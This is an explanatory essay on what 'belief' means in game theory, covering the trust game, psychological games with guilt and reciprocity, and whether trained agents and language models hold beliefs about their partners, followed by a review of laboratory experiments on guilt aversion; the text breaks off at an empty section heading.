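# Do trained agents have beliefs about others? Belief in game theory and belief in learned policies

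## What does game theory mean by a belief?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result also depends on what others do. Economists use it to study auctions, bargaining and price wars, and computer scientists use it for programs that must act alongside other programs. The theory describes players by what they want and what they believe. Beliefs matter because a sensible choice depends on a guess about the other players, and often on a guess about their guesses.

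Researchers now use the same words for artificial agents, writing that a trained program "trusts" its partner or "believes" that the partner will cooperate. Often they have observed only the program's moves. Whether the words apply to such programs depends on what they originally meant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game as a set of players, the strategies open to each, and a utility function for each. A strategy is a plan that covers every point at which the player might have to move. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the player likes better. In *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020) use "payoff" for the material result and "utility" for the value the player puts on it. In their theory, utility can also depend on beliefs.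 For a player who cares only about her own money, payoff and utility are the same.

### The trust game

In a game between a truster and a trustee, the truster moves first and may stay out, which ends the game. If she trusts instead, the trustee chooses between sharing and grabbing.

| Truster | Trustee | Truster's payoff | Trustee's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays out | does not move | 5 | 5 |
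| trusts | shares | 10 | 10 |
| trusts | grabs | 0 | 14 |

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) treats trust as a risk that a player takes voluntarily because of what she believes about the other player's behaviour.

Suppose the truster cares only about her own money and assigns probability *p* to the trustee sharing. The expected utility of a choice is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. Trusting is therefore worth 10 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 10*p*, while staying out is worth 5. With a belief of 0.6, for example, trusting is worth 6, so she should trust. With any belief below 0.5 she should stay out, and at exactly 0.5 the two choices are equally good. Game theorists call a strategy a best response to a belief when no other strategy has a higher expected utility under that belief, so trusting is a best response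 to any belief of 0.5 or more.

The number *p* is a fact about the truster. If the trustee has already decided to grab, a truster with a belief of 0.6 still trusts and gets nothing. Her choice is rational in the theory's sense because it fits her own probabilities, whether or not those probabilities are good.

A trustee who also cares only about money will grab, since 14 is more than 10. A truster who is sure of this has a belief of 0 and stays out. Staying out and planning to grab are best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium. Each player ends with 5, whereas sharing would have given each of them 10.

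Beliefs should also change with evidence. A conditional belief is the probability a player gives to one event supposing that another has happened. By Bayes' rule, it equals the probability that both events happen divided by the probability of the evidence. Suppose the truster thinks that a quarter of trustees always share and the rest share one time in five. Her belief that a stranger will share is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, and she stays out. If she then learns that this trustee shared with somebody yesterday, her belief that the trustee always shares rises to 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625. Her belief that the trustee will share today rises to 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.7, which changes her best response even though the payoffs are the same.

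### Beliefs about beliefs

The truster's *p* is a first-order belief, meaning a probability distribution over facts or over what another player will do. A second-order belief is a belief about another player's first-order belief, such as the trustee's belief about how likely the truster thought sharing was. If the trustee assumes that the truster is rational and cares only about money, she can infer from being trusted that *p* was at least 0.5. If she had thought 0.4 and 0.6 equally likely, she can now rule out 0.4.

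Under the strict definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a second-order belief is about pairs, each combining what the other player will do with what that player believes. For example, a trustee might think that half of all trusters trust, and that half of all trusters have a belief of 0.6 and the rest a belief of 0.4. Everybody is rational if the trusters who trust are the ones with 0.6, but nobody is if they are the ones with 0.4. We couldn't distinguish these two cases if we listed moves and beliefs separately.

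The sequence can continue past second-order expectations. John Harsanyi, the economist who gave the problem its standard treatment, studied games whose players do not know each other's payoffs, such as two firms competing on price when neither knows the other's costs or how much the other knows about its own. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) observed that a player's choice in such a game depends on what she expects the other's payoffs to be, what she thinks the other expects hers to be, what she thinks the other thinks she expects, and so on without end. The number of expectations also grows with the number of players. In a ten-player game, each player needs 9 first-order expectations and 81 second-order ones.

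His way out was the type. A type is a label that bundles a player's private information with a probability distribution over the labels of the other players. Harsanyi's own types carried beliefs about payoffs. Later theorists, as Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2016), in *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, recount, took over the device for beliefs about strategies, which is the use the trust game needs. Let there be two types of truster and two types of trustee, and let chance draw one of each with these probabilities, which both players know:

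| | Warm trustee (shares) | Cold trustee (grabs) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful truster (trusts) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Wary truster (stays out) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Each player knows her own type and conditions on it. A hopeful truster divides the probability in the warm trustee's column by her row's total, so she expects sharing with probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A wary truster expects it with probability 0.4. The warm trustee must care about something besides money, since sharing costs her 4. The same calculation down the columns shows that a warm trustee expects trust with probability 0.6 and a cold one with probability 0.4. This gives the hopeful truster's second-order belief: with probability 0.6 she faces a warm trustee, who will share and expects trust with probability 0.6, and with probability 0.4 she faces a cold one, who will grab and expects trust with probability 0.4. Repeating the substitution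 gives her third-order belief and every higher one, so the table's four numbers determine an infinite hierarchy of beliefs.

This is hard to believe as an account of what goes on in a person's head. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* states that the standard approach gives players an infinite depth of reasoning, because every type implies an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. The opening lottery is often a fiction too. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Bayesian Games* acknowledge that the situation being modeled often has no earlier stage at which the players received signals and drew inferences from them. It is therefore unclear whether these probabilities are in the players' minds or only in the model.

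### Two readings of "belief"

On what may be called the mental reading, *p* measures a state that the truster is in before she moves. That state helps to produce her choice, and if it had been different, she might have chosen differently. On the as-if reading, *p* is part of the theorist's description of her behaviour. Saying that she has a belief of 0.6 means that she chooses as if she maximised expected utility with that number, whatever happens inside her.

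If a truster who cares only about money chooses to trust, her choice shows only that *p* is at least 0.5. If she declines when the payoff for staying out is raised to 7, her belief lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and further offers would narrow the range. On the as-if reading, finding out what she believes consists entirely of observing such choices. On the mental reading, the choices are a way of measuring her belief, and the measurement can be wrong because she may trust out of habit without ever thinking about the trustee.

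Harsanyi took the as-if side, at least in his definitions. In a footnote, he defines a player's subjective probabilities "in terms of his own choice behavior". This is in the tradition of Leonard Savage, who proved that sufficiently consistent choices fit some set of probabilities and utilities. Many economists have taken the same side. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) examines a strict version of this view, the "mindless economics" that Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued for in 2008. In this version, only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.

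Dietrich and List reject both claims. Sciences keep finding new things to observe, so there is no good reason to admit only choices as evidence and exclude what people report or what physiologists measure. A theory can also be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists, for example, use pots as evidence for theories about how people lived. Dietrich and List place mental states at a higher level than brain processes and think explanations of action belong at that level, so they do not conclude that economists should study neurons instead.

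The dispute is still open. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that philosophers typically take the mental reading and economists the as-if reading. He prefers the mental reading for describing what agents do, but holds that a theory of how they ought to choose needs the behavioural reading. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, is closer to the economists, arguing that even someone who wants everyday psychological explanations should interpret the preferences in these models behaviourally.

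The dispute over what "belief" means can stay fairly academic for human players, because hardly anyone doubts that a person who hands money to a stranger has some expectation about the stranger, even if the theorist's *p* describes it poorly. We can't assume that a trained program has any such expectation, so whether it has beliefs about others can depend on which meaning we choose.

### Trained programs as players

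*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a cycle in which an agent observes the state of its environment, acts, receives a numerical reward and a new state, and uses the record to update its policy. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent has observed into a probability for each available action. In *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Suppose such an agent plays the truster, receives the truster's payoffs as reward, and meets trustees of whom 60 per cent share. Trusting earns 6 on average and staying out earns 5, so successful training raises the probability of trusting until the agent nearly always trusts. It then acts as a player with a belief of 0.6 would, although its reward never depended on whether the network estimated how often trustees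 share.

Language models are trained differently. Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. The system card for *Claude Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) lists public internet text, public and private datasets and synthetic data among the sources. Further training then teaches the model to answer requests, partly through reinforcement learning, with rewards that come from human judgments or from tasks with checkable answers. To make the model a player, an experimenter describes the rules and payoffs in words and treats the reply as the move. The policy here is the mapping from the text the model is given to the probabilities of its replies. Unlike the agent in the previous paragraph, a language model may never have played the game for reward, but it has probably been trained on many descriptions of people who trusted, shared and cheated.

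Either kind of agent can hold what it has learned about others in its weights or in its context. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training sets, and in most experiments they stay fixed during play. The context is what the agent observes or has in memory when it makes a choice. For a language model, the context is text. In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026), the model receives the history of a repeated game as earlier messages, two for each past round plus one more, so six remembered rounds make thirteen messages. Clearing the context removes that knowledge of the partner but leaves the weights unchanged.

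An agent can adapt to a partner using only its context. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, although both would gain from mutual cooperation. One agent learned against a pool of simple opponents, each with fixed probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent received no label identifying its opponent, but within a single episode of 100 rounds it used the history so far to move towards a best response to that opponent.

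Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, varied both a model's weights and its context in a trust game. The model has $10 and can send any whole-dollar amount to a person, who receives triple that amount and can return some of it. To change the weights, they trained copies of the language model Qwen3-32B on invented documents that described users of AI as mostly helping others or mostly exploiting them. Without a record of the partner's behavior, the copy that had read about helpful users expected more money back and sent more. To change the context, they supplied records of the partner's past exchanges. The copy that had read about exploiters sent $7.3 to a partner with ten generous exchanges on record and almost nothing to one with ten exploitative exchanges.

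One result does not fit the reading of this as Bayes' rule, with a prior in the weights and evidence in the context. After three exploitative exchanges both copies sent nothing, but after ten the copy that had read about helpful users sent $4.3. Under any ordinary prior, the seven additional exploitative exchanges should have lowered its belief that the money would come back, yet it sent more.

A trained policy's choices can vary with its past and its partner's record, much as a believing player's would, though they don't always change in the direction a belief would lead them to. On the as-if reading, having a belief just means making choices that fit probabilities well enough. On the mental reading, something inside the policy must represent what the partner will do and help cause the policy's move. Which reading fits a trained policy?

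## What changes when preferences depend on beliefs?

In the trust game as described so far, the trustee doesn't need any beliefs about the truster. She has already trusted him by the time he moves, and he knows exactly what each choice leads to. If he shares, they each get 10. If he grabs, he gets 14 and she gets nothing. Her expectations don't change either result.

Generosity alone doesn't change this. Suppose the trustee is an altruist who values each unit of the truster's money at a fraction *a* of a unit of his own. Sharing is then worth 10 + 10*a* to him and grabbing is worth 14, so he shares if *a* is above 0.4. Or suppose he dislikes inequality and subtracts an amount *b* for every unit he ends up ahead of her. Grabbing puts him 14 ahead and is worth 14 − 14*b*, so he shares if *b* is above about 0.29. In both cases he assigns a fixed value to each outcome, and learning that the truster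 had been sure he would share, or nearly sure he wouldn't, would not change those values.

A trustee who feels guilty about disappointing people will mind grabbing the money more if the truster expected him to share it. The money is the same either way, so a single number can't represent his utility for that ending. In ordinary game theory, a utility function has the form *u*(*z*), where *z* is a complete record of the moves. A guilty trustee's utility also depends on beliefs, so it has the form *u*(*z*, beliefs). Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989) introduced games with such utilities in *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* and called them psychological games.

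Battigalli and Dufwenberg quote an example in which only one person makes a choice. She can send a friend flowers or chocolates. He likes either gift, and she enjoys surprising him. If he expects flowers, she sends chocolates, and if he expects chocolates, she sends flowers. An equilibrium requires his expectation to be right, so she can't settle on either gift, and in the only equilibrium she picks each with probability one half. In an ordinary game with one active player and finitely many options, the player always has a best option to settle on, whatever the payoffs.

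Preferences can depend on yes-or-no beliefs as well as on precise probabilities. *Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) defines utility over descriptions of a situation, so a player can prefer one situation to another only if the game's language can express the difference. If the language describes only moves, the game is an ordinary one. If it also has sentences such as "Alice expects a proposal", Bob can prefer to propose when Alice doesn't expect it and to wait when she does.

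Harsanyi's games also have types and infinite hierarchies of beliefs, but Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009) explain in *Dynamic psychological games* that they differ from psychological games in what the beliefs are about. Players in Harsanyi's games have beliefs about fixed facts, such as a rival's costs, and the theorist specifies these beliefs at the start. In a psychological game, the beliefs are about what people will do, which is what the theorist is trying to work out. The value of an ending therefore depends on the solution of the game.

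### Guilt in the trust game

Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*, give a guilt-averse player this utility:

own payoff − *θ* × (what the other player expected to get − what she got)

The bracket counts as zero if she got at least what she expected. His guilt sensitivity, *θ*, is the amount of money he would give up to spare her one unit of disappointment.

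A truster who plans to trust and gives sharing a probability of *p* expects to get 10*p*. If the trustee grabs, she gets nothing, which is 10*p* less than she expected. With *θ* = 1, grabbing is therefore worth 14 − 10*p* to him. He doesn't know *p*, so he uses *q*, his average estimate of it, and values grabbing at 14 − 10*q*. Sharing is worth 10, so he shares if *q* is above 0.4, grabs if it is below 0.4, and is indifferent at 0.4. For example, grabbing is worth 11 to him when *q* is 0.3 and 7 when *q* is 0.7.

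One could also write *q* directly into his utility, as early papers on guilt did. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show in the 2009 paper that his choices would be the same, but they see an advantage in using *p*, which separates her actual expectation, the thing he cares about, from his uncertainty about it. With *p*, he can be mistaken about how badly he has treated her.

The relevant *q* is his estimate after she has trusted him. If he believes she is rational and cares only about money, he can infer from her trust, as before, that *p* was at least 0.5. If he initially thought 0.1 and 0.6 were equally likely, he would now rule out 0.1, and his estimate would rise from 0.35 to 0.6. Grabbing would then be worth 8 to him instead of 10.5, so he would share.

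Whatever he thought at first, his *q* is now at least 0.5, so grabbing is worth at most 9 to him and he will share. If she can follow this reasoning, she is certain that he will share, so she trusts him. If he can follow hers, his *q* is 1 and grabbing is worth only 4. The same reasoning holds for any *θ* above 0.8. If each player can reason about the other this far, they end with 10 each, rather than the 5 each they would get if both wanted only money.

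Geanakoplos and his co-authors could not express this because the only beliefs in their utilities were the player's own from before play began. In their 2009 paper, Battigalli and Dufwenberg let utility also depend on updated beliefs, other people's beliefs and players' plans, and they don't assume that players have reached an equilibrium. Their 2022 survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature* simplifies the utility so that the only beliefs in it are first-order ones, the player's own and other people's. They report that this covers nearly all the motives that anyone has modelled.

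The step from *p* to 10*p* relies on the unstated assumption that the truster meant to trust. Battigalli and colleagues distinguish a player's plan, which is a belief about her own future moves, from the moves she makes. If the trustee thinks she intended to stay out and trusted him by mistake, he should also think that she expected 5 and that grabbing will let her down by 5, whatever her *p* was. So he needs beliefs about both her intentions and her forecast.

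Guilt can also explain why a bare promise sometimes works. If the trustee promises to share and the truster believes him, her *p* goes up. If he knows that she believes him, his *q* goes up too, and he would feel guiltier about breaking the promise. The survey attributes this argument to a 2006 paper by Gary Charness and Dufwenberg. But the formula treats every expectation as equally binding. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that a passenger might want to give nothing to a taxi driver who expects her entire wallet as a tip.

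### Reciprocity

Reciprocity is the wish to be kind to those who are kind and unkind to those who are unkind. It involves beliefs because kindness depends on what a person intended. The survey gives a definition that Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger published in 2004. One player's kindness to another is the payoff she believes she is giving him, minus the midpoint between the least and the most she believes she could have given him.

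By trusting, the truster believes she gives the trustee 10*p* + 14(1 − *p*) = 14 − 4*p*. By staying out she would have given him 5. The midpoint of these is 9.5 − 2*p*, so the kindness of trusting is

(14 − 4*p*) − (9.5 − 2*p*) = 4.5 − 2*p*

and the trustee estimates it at 4.5 − 2*q*. The more confident he thinks she was that he would share, the less kind her trust looks. A truster who is sure of him expects to double her own money and leave him with 10. One who expects him to grab is handing him 14 at her own expense.

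A reciprocal trustee has the utility

own payoff + *θ* × (his kindness to her) × (her kindness to him)

His choice gives her either 10 or 0, with a midpoint of 5, so sharing has a kindness of 5 and grabbing a kindness of −5. Trusting is always somewhat kind, and if *θ* is 1 he shares at every value of *q*. With a weaker sensitivity of 0.125 his choice depends on *q*, and he shares only while it is below 0.65. (The two sensitivities are in different units, so nothing follows from one being larger than the other.)

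| Trustee's estimate *q* | Guilt, *θ* = 1: share / grab | Choice | Kindness of trusting | Reciprocity, *θ* = 0.125: share / grab | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 / 12 | grabs | 4.1 | 12.6 / 11.4 | shares |
| 0.5 | 10 / 9 | shares | 3.5 | 12.2 / 11.8 | shares |
| 0.8 | 10 / 6 | shares | 2.9 | 11.8 / 12.2 | grabs |

The trustee can hold an estimate of 0.2 only if he thinks the truster trusted him for some reason besides money. As *q* rises, guilt pushes him towards sharing and reciprocity pushes him towards grabbing. An observer who sees him share at 0.5 can't tell whether he is motivated by guilt, reciprocity or simple altruism. Signs of emotion wouldn't settle it either. A trustee who shares to avoid guilt never feels any, whereas a reciprocal one may feel well disposed towards the truster when he shares.

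Reciprocity is also harder than guilt to transfer from one game to another, because kindness depends on what a player could have done but didn't. Suppose the truster could also set off a bomb that leaves both players with −100. If *p* is 0.5, the most she could give the trustee is 12 and the least is −100, so the midpoint is −44. Staying out then has a kindness of 49, compared with −3.5 without the bomb. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger avoid this by ignoring options that hurt both players, as did Matthew Rabin, who built the first model of reciprocity as a psychological game.

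Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, gives what may be the cleanest demonstration that such preferences don't fit the ordinary form. Two people choose between the opera and a boxing match. Each wants company, but they prefer different events. With player 1's payoff written first:

| | Player 2: opera | Player 2: boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
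| **Player 1: boxing** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 will choose boxing and that she expects him to choose boxing too. Her choice then helps them both, so he has no reason to reward or punish her. He chooses boxing and gets 1 instead of 0.

Now suppose he still believes that she will choose boxing, but thinks she expects him to choose opera. As he sees it, she could have had 1 by joining him and is giving it up to keep him from getting 2. If this makes him angry enough, he will choose opera, giving up 1 to deny her 2. If she reasons about him in the same way, opera for him and boxing for her is a hostile equilibrium in which each gets nothing.

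Player 2 is going to the boxing in both cases, so player 1 chooses between the same two outcomes. He strictly prefers (boxing, boxing) to (opera, boxing) in the friendly case, and the reverse in the hostile case. No fixed payoffs for the two outcomes can produce both preferences. Only his second-order belief differs between the cases. Rabin expects such motives to matter less as the stakes rise, and with large enough payoffs his equilibria are roughly the ordinary Nash equilibria.

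### What others will think

People also care about what others will think of them afterwards. Battigalli and Dufwenberg write a simple image concern as

own payoff + *θ* × (observer's probability that the player behaved well − observer's probability that he behaved badly)

In a variant, the player cares about the observer's opinion of his character. His utility is the sum of his own payoff, the satisfaction or dissatisfaction he gets from good and bad deeds for their own sake, and *θ* times the observer's estimate of how much he cares about doing good. A person who cares little may give up some of his own payoff to look as if he cares a lot. This could explain why some people who seldom give to charity anonymously are happy to give under their own names.

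When players care about an observer's opinion, what she learns after the last move can change how they play, because her opinion depends on what she sees. Game theorists usually don't specify this information in ordinary games, because there it can't affect their predictions. In a model of cheating by Martin Dufwenberg and Martin A. Dufwenberg, which the survey retells, a person rolls a die in private, reports a number and receives that amount, except that a six counts as zero. An audience sees the report but not the roll. The player's utility is the report minus *θ* times the audience's estimate of how much he has overstated.

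Suppose *θ* = 3. If the audience expected honesty, a report of 5 would arouse no suspicion, so everybody would report 5. But if the audience expected everybody to report 5, it would estimate the average overstatement at 2.5, and reporting 5 would be worth 5 − 3 × 2.5 = −2.5. Reporting zero would be better, because nobody could take it for cheating. So neither honesty nor maximal lying is an equilibrium, and the model predicts partial lying for any *θ* above 2. If the audience could see the die, the model would predict that the player tells the truth, because overstating by 1 would add 1 to the player's utility and subtract 3.

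Something similar can happen in the trust game if sharing gives the truster 12 with probability 5/6 and nothing with probability 1/6, which still averages 10, and she never learns why she got nothing. Suppose one trustee hates disappointing her, another hates being blamed by her, and each thinks she is certain that he will share. The first shares if his guilt sensitivity is high enough. The second expects her to attribute getting nothing to bad luck, so he grabs, however much he would hate the blame. If she learned what he had done, he would have the same reason to share as the first.

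### When a player's own plan enters the utility

Disappointment resembles guilt, except that the shortfall is in the player's own payoff. The utility of a player prone to disappointment is her payoff minus *θ* times the amount by which it falls below what she expected. Her expectation depends partly on what she planned to do.

Suppose *θ* is 1, and she can take 0.7 for certain or make a bet that pays 2 or nothing with equal chances. If she plans to take the safe amount, she expects 0.7, and taking it is worth 0.7. Switching to the bet at the last minute would be worth 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, because she would have an even chance of falling 0.7 short of what she expected, so she keeps to her plan. If she plans to bet, she expects 1. The bet is then worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and switching to the safe amount would be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so she keeps to that plan too.

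The same person with the same tastes can therefore rationally do either, and she would be worse off if she departed from whichever plan she had made. With ordinary utilities, two plans can both be optimal only if she is indifferent between them. The survey calls a plan rational if she would still want to carry it out given the expectations it creates. Finding such a plan is a fixed-point problem, because working out what to do under those expectations must lead her back to the same plan.

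Sometimes she can't keep to any definite plan. Let the safe amount be 0.5 and *θ* be 3, and suppose a shortfall of up to 0.5 doesn't bother her. If she plans to play safe, she expects so little that losing the bet wouldn't hurt, so the bet is worth 1 and she switches to it. If she plans to bet, a loss would hurt and the bet is worth only 0.25, so she switches back to the safe 0.5. The only plan she can keep is to bet with probability 2/3, which makes both options worth 0.5.

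The guilt-averse trustee does not have this problem. His utility depends on the truster's expectations, not on his own plan, so he can work out *q* and compare two numbers.

### Is the new theory necessary?

Some theorists reply that one can always turn a psychological game back into an ordinary one. Rabin's example shows that changing the payoffs isn't enough, but one can also add a move. In the die game, the audience could report its estimate of the overstatement and lose the square of its error. Its expected loss would be the variance of the true figure plus the squared distance between its report and its average estimate, so it would do best to report that average. If the player's utility then depends on the audience's report instead of its belief, every utility depends only on moves again, and the player faces the same problem as before, as long as he thinks the audience is rational.

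Battigalli and Dufwenberg accept that such translations can be useful, but they object that the translated game misdescribes the real one, in which the audience only watches. They add that nobody has shown that every interesting psychological game has a translation. The only article they know of on the subject, by Van Kolpin in 1992, covers just the class of games that Geanakoplos and his co-authors had defined, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg find its assumptions too convoluted to be practical. Even where the translation works, it seems to keep the belief under another name, since the report can replace the belief only because the two are equal.

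The other objection, from economists who hold the as-if reading of belief, is harder to answer. They argue that if beliefs only describe choices, it makes no sense to say that a person also *cares* about them, or to try to measure them. The objection reflects a real difficulty, which is that different beliefs and motives can produce the same choices. Suppose an experimenter raises the trustee's payoff from grabbing, without telling the truster, and the trustee stops sharing when it reaches 15. If guilt is his motive, then 10 × *θ* × *q* must equal 5. He could have a sensitivity *θ* of 1 and an estimate *q* of 0.5, or a sensitivity of 0.5 and an estimate of 1. An altruist with an *a* of 0.5 would also switch at 15, and his choice does not depend on *q*.

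Battigalli and Dufwenberg grant that choices alone often can't separate a belief-dependent utility from the beliefs it depends on, but they don't consider this a serious problem. They say that standard methods for inferring utilities from choices also need far-fetched assumptions, and that similar assumptions would in principle allow the separation for some belief-dependent motives, such as guilt. Much like Dietrich and List, they also reject the rule that economists may use only concepts derivable from choices. Models that include guilt make testable predictions, as a scientific theory should, and some of those predictions have turned out wrong.

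This is a good answer to the charge that talk of caring about beliefs is meaningless, but it doesn't tell us which of the three trustees we are observing. To find out, we have to learn about *q* from something other than the choice it is supposed to explain, or change *q* while keeping the monetary payoffs fixed. With people, experimenters can ask the trustee for his estimate or tell him what the truster guessed.

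### What a player must have

To be guilt-averse in this sense, a trustee needs an estimate of what the truster expected, and that estimate must be separable from the events that produced it. In the plain trust game the two occur together, because when she trusts him, he concludes that her *p* was at least 0.5. A trustee who follows the rule "share with anyone who trusts you" makes the same move without any estimate. If a reliable friend of hers tells both trustees that she trusted on a dare and gave sharing a probability of only 0.1, her move and the payoffs stay the same, but the guilt-averse trustee's estimate falls. Grabbing is now worth 13 to him if his sensitivity is 1, so he grabs, while the rule-follower still shares.

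A longer rule could cover the friend's report, since it is also part of the trustee's history. But if the trustee is acting on his estimate *q*, then a promise, an overheard remark and a friend's report that lead to the same *q* should have the same effect on his choice, including in combinations he has never met.

The trustee also needs a utility that responds to the estimate, upwards for guilt and downwards for reciprocity. A trustee who wants only money can know exactly what the truster expected and still grab. He would grab at every value of *q*, so you could never tell from his choices in this game that he knew.

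## How have experimenters tested whether people act on beliefs?

The simplest way to find out what a trustee thinks the truster expected is to ask him. Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000) did this in *Measuring Beliefs in an Experimental Lost Wallet Game*. In their game, the first player can keep *x* guilders, which ends the game, or leave them and let the second player divide 20 guilders between the two of them. The experimenters varied *x* and asked second players how much they thought the first players expected to get.

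Second players who thought the first player expected more gave more, as guilt would predict. But they didn't give more when *x* was larger, which is harder to reconcile with guilt. A first player who cares only about money will leave 16 guilders only if she expects at least 16 back, so a second player who reasons this way should feel guiltier about giving little when *x* is high. Woods and Servátka (2016), in *Testing Psychological Forward Induction and the Updating of Beliefs*, point out that guilt predicts more giving at higher *x* only if second players draw this inference. The second players may not have drawn it, and it would often have been wrong, because many of the first players who left the money expected less than *x* back.

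In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) ran the trust game with the payoffs given earlier, paid in dollars, except that sharing gave the truster $12 with probability 5/6 and otherwise nothing. Trustees chose before they knew whether their truster had trusted them. After collecting the choices, the experimenters asked trusters to guess what percentage of trustees had chosen to share, and asked trustees to guess the average guess of the trusters who had trusted. Anyone who came within five percentage points earned $5.

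Charness and Dufwenberg ran five versions of the experiment, and in each one trustees who shared guessed higher on average than those who grabbed, by 15 to 30 points. When nobody could send messages, the sharers' average guess was 54 and the grabbers' was 40. Letting trustees send a message first raised the proportion who shared from 44 to 67 per cent and trustees' average guess from 46 to 64. These results fit guilt, whereas reciprocity would make trustees with higher guesses less willing to share.

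### Does the choice shape the answer?

Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that they could not rule out another explanation, the false consensus effect, which is people's tendency to think that others are like themselves. A trustee who shares out of altruism may assume that most trustees would share and that trusters know this, so he will say that trusters expect sharing. His answer then follows from his choice, and a different belief would not have changed what he did.

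Vanberg (2008) notes in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* that such a belief can be reasonable, despite its name. Suppose a trustee thinks it equally likely that 70 or 30 per cent of trustees share, and that trusters know which figure is correct. If he is inclined to share, his own inclination is a sample of one that favours the higher figure. By Bayes' rule, the probability of that figure rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so he should estimate the trusters' guess at 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58. A trustee inclined to grab should estimate it at 42. This gap of 16 points is about as large as the one Charness and Dufwenberg found without messages, even though nobody in the example feels guilt.

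Neither order of questions solves the problem. Charness and Dufwenberg asked for guesses after the choices so that the questions couldn't affect the choices, but the choices could then affect the guesses. Asking first might have made trustees think about expectations they would otherwise have ignored.

### Telling the trustee what the truster expects

For *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2010), Ellingsen, Johannesson, Torsvik and Tjøtta asked trusters what they expected and showed each answer to the trustee before he chose. His estimate *q* then came from her answer instead of his own inclinations. They also tried this in a dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give the other. *Public goods games and psychological utility* (Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi, 2016) reports that the disclosed expectations were not significantly correlated with what people gave. Ellingsen and his co-authors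 concluded that guilt aversion was absent and that earlier experimenters might have been measuring false consensus.

The design has an ethical difficulty. The experimenters didn't tell the trusters that their partners would see their answers, because trusters who knew could have exaggerated their expectations to get more money. Ellingsen and his co-authors replied that they had told nobody anything false, and that no participant complained on learning what had happened.

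Khalmetski and colleagues objected in 2015 that the average might combine two kinds of people. Some dictators may enjoy exceeding expectations, and so give less when the recipient expects more, because high expectations are harder to exceed. Khalmetski and colleagues had each dictator choose how much to give for each of several disclosed expectations. They too found no overall correlation, but among the dictators who responded significantly to expectations, about 70 per cent gave more when the recipient expected more and about 30 per cent gave less. The smaller group would have to respond more than twice as strongly to cancel out the larger one exactly, but the groups need not cancel exactly, since a correlation can be too small to detect without being zero.

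Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, suggest that disclosing an expectation may also seem pushy. A trustee may enjoy being kind when he works out for himself that someone is relying on him, but resent reading that she expects his money. They call this speculation, but if it is right, disclosure changes the trustee's opinion of the truster as well as his estimate of what she expects.

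The result may also depend on the game. Dhami and colleagues disclosed partners' expectations in a public goods game, in which two players each decide how much to pay into a fund that benefits both. People did contribute more when their partner expected more. Guilt was the stronger motive for 95 per cent of those whose individual responses were statistically significant.

### Switching partners after a promise

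Vanberg wanted to know whether people keep promises because of the expectations they have raised or because they dislike breaking their word. In an ordinary experiment the two reasons occur together, because a promise also raises the other person's expectations. To separate them, he let pairs of participants exchange messages, in which most promised to share. He then picked one member of each pair at random to be the dictator, who faced the same choice as Charness and Dufwenberg's trustees, with euros instead of dollars.

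Before the dictators chose, the computer gave half of them a new recipient from another pair. These dictators knew about the switch and could read the messages their new recipient had received. The recipients didn't know whether a switch had occurred, so someone who had received a promise had the same reason to expect sharing in either case. Vanberg measured the dictators' second-order beliefs by asking them to guess which of five answers, from certain sharing to certain grabbing, the recipient had ticked. He scored these answers from 0 to 1.

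Without a switch, 69 per cent of dictators shared and their average second-order belief was 0.76. With a switch, only 54 per cent shared, although their average belief was still 0.71. The dictators who had made a promise show the pattern most clearly:

| Recipient | Dictator's average second-order belief | Dictators who shared |
|---|---|---|
| The person he made the promise to | 0.80 | 73% |
| A new partner who had a promise from someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
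| A new partner without a promise | 0.62 | 52% |

Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping their own promises, whatever the other person expects. If dictators acted only on what they thought the recipient expected, it shouldn't matter whose promise had led them to think so. With only six sessions to compare, Vanberg's test could have missed a small difference in beliefs between the first two rows. But such a difference probably can't explain the drop in sharing, because beliefs fell more from the second row to the third, and sharing hardly changed.

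In *Promises and Expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2014) object that Vanberg varied expectations only among dictators who had promised their recipient nothing. A dictator may feel no duty to meet hopes that a stranger raised, but still feel guilty about disappointing hopes he raised himself. Ederer and Stremitzer make the same criticism of Ellingsen and his co-authors, whose experiments involved no promises.

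### Changing expectations by chance

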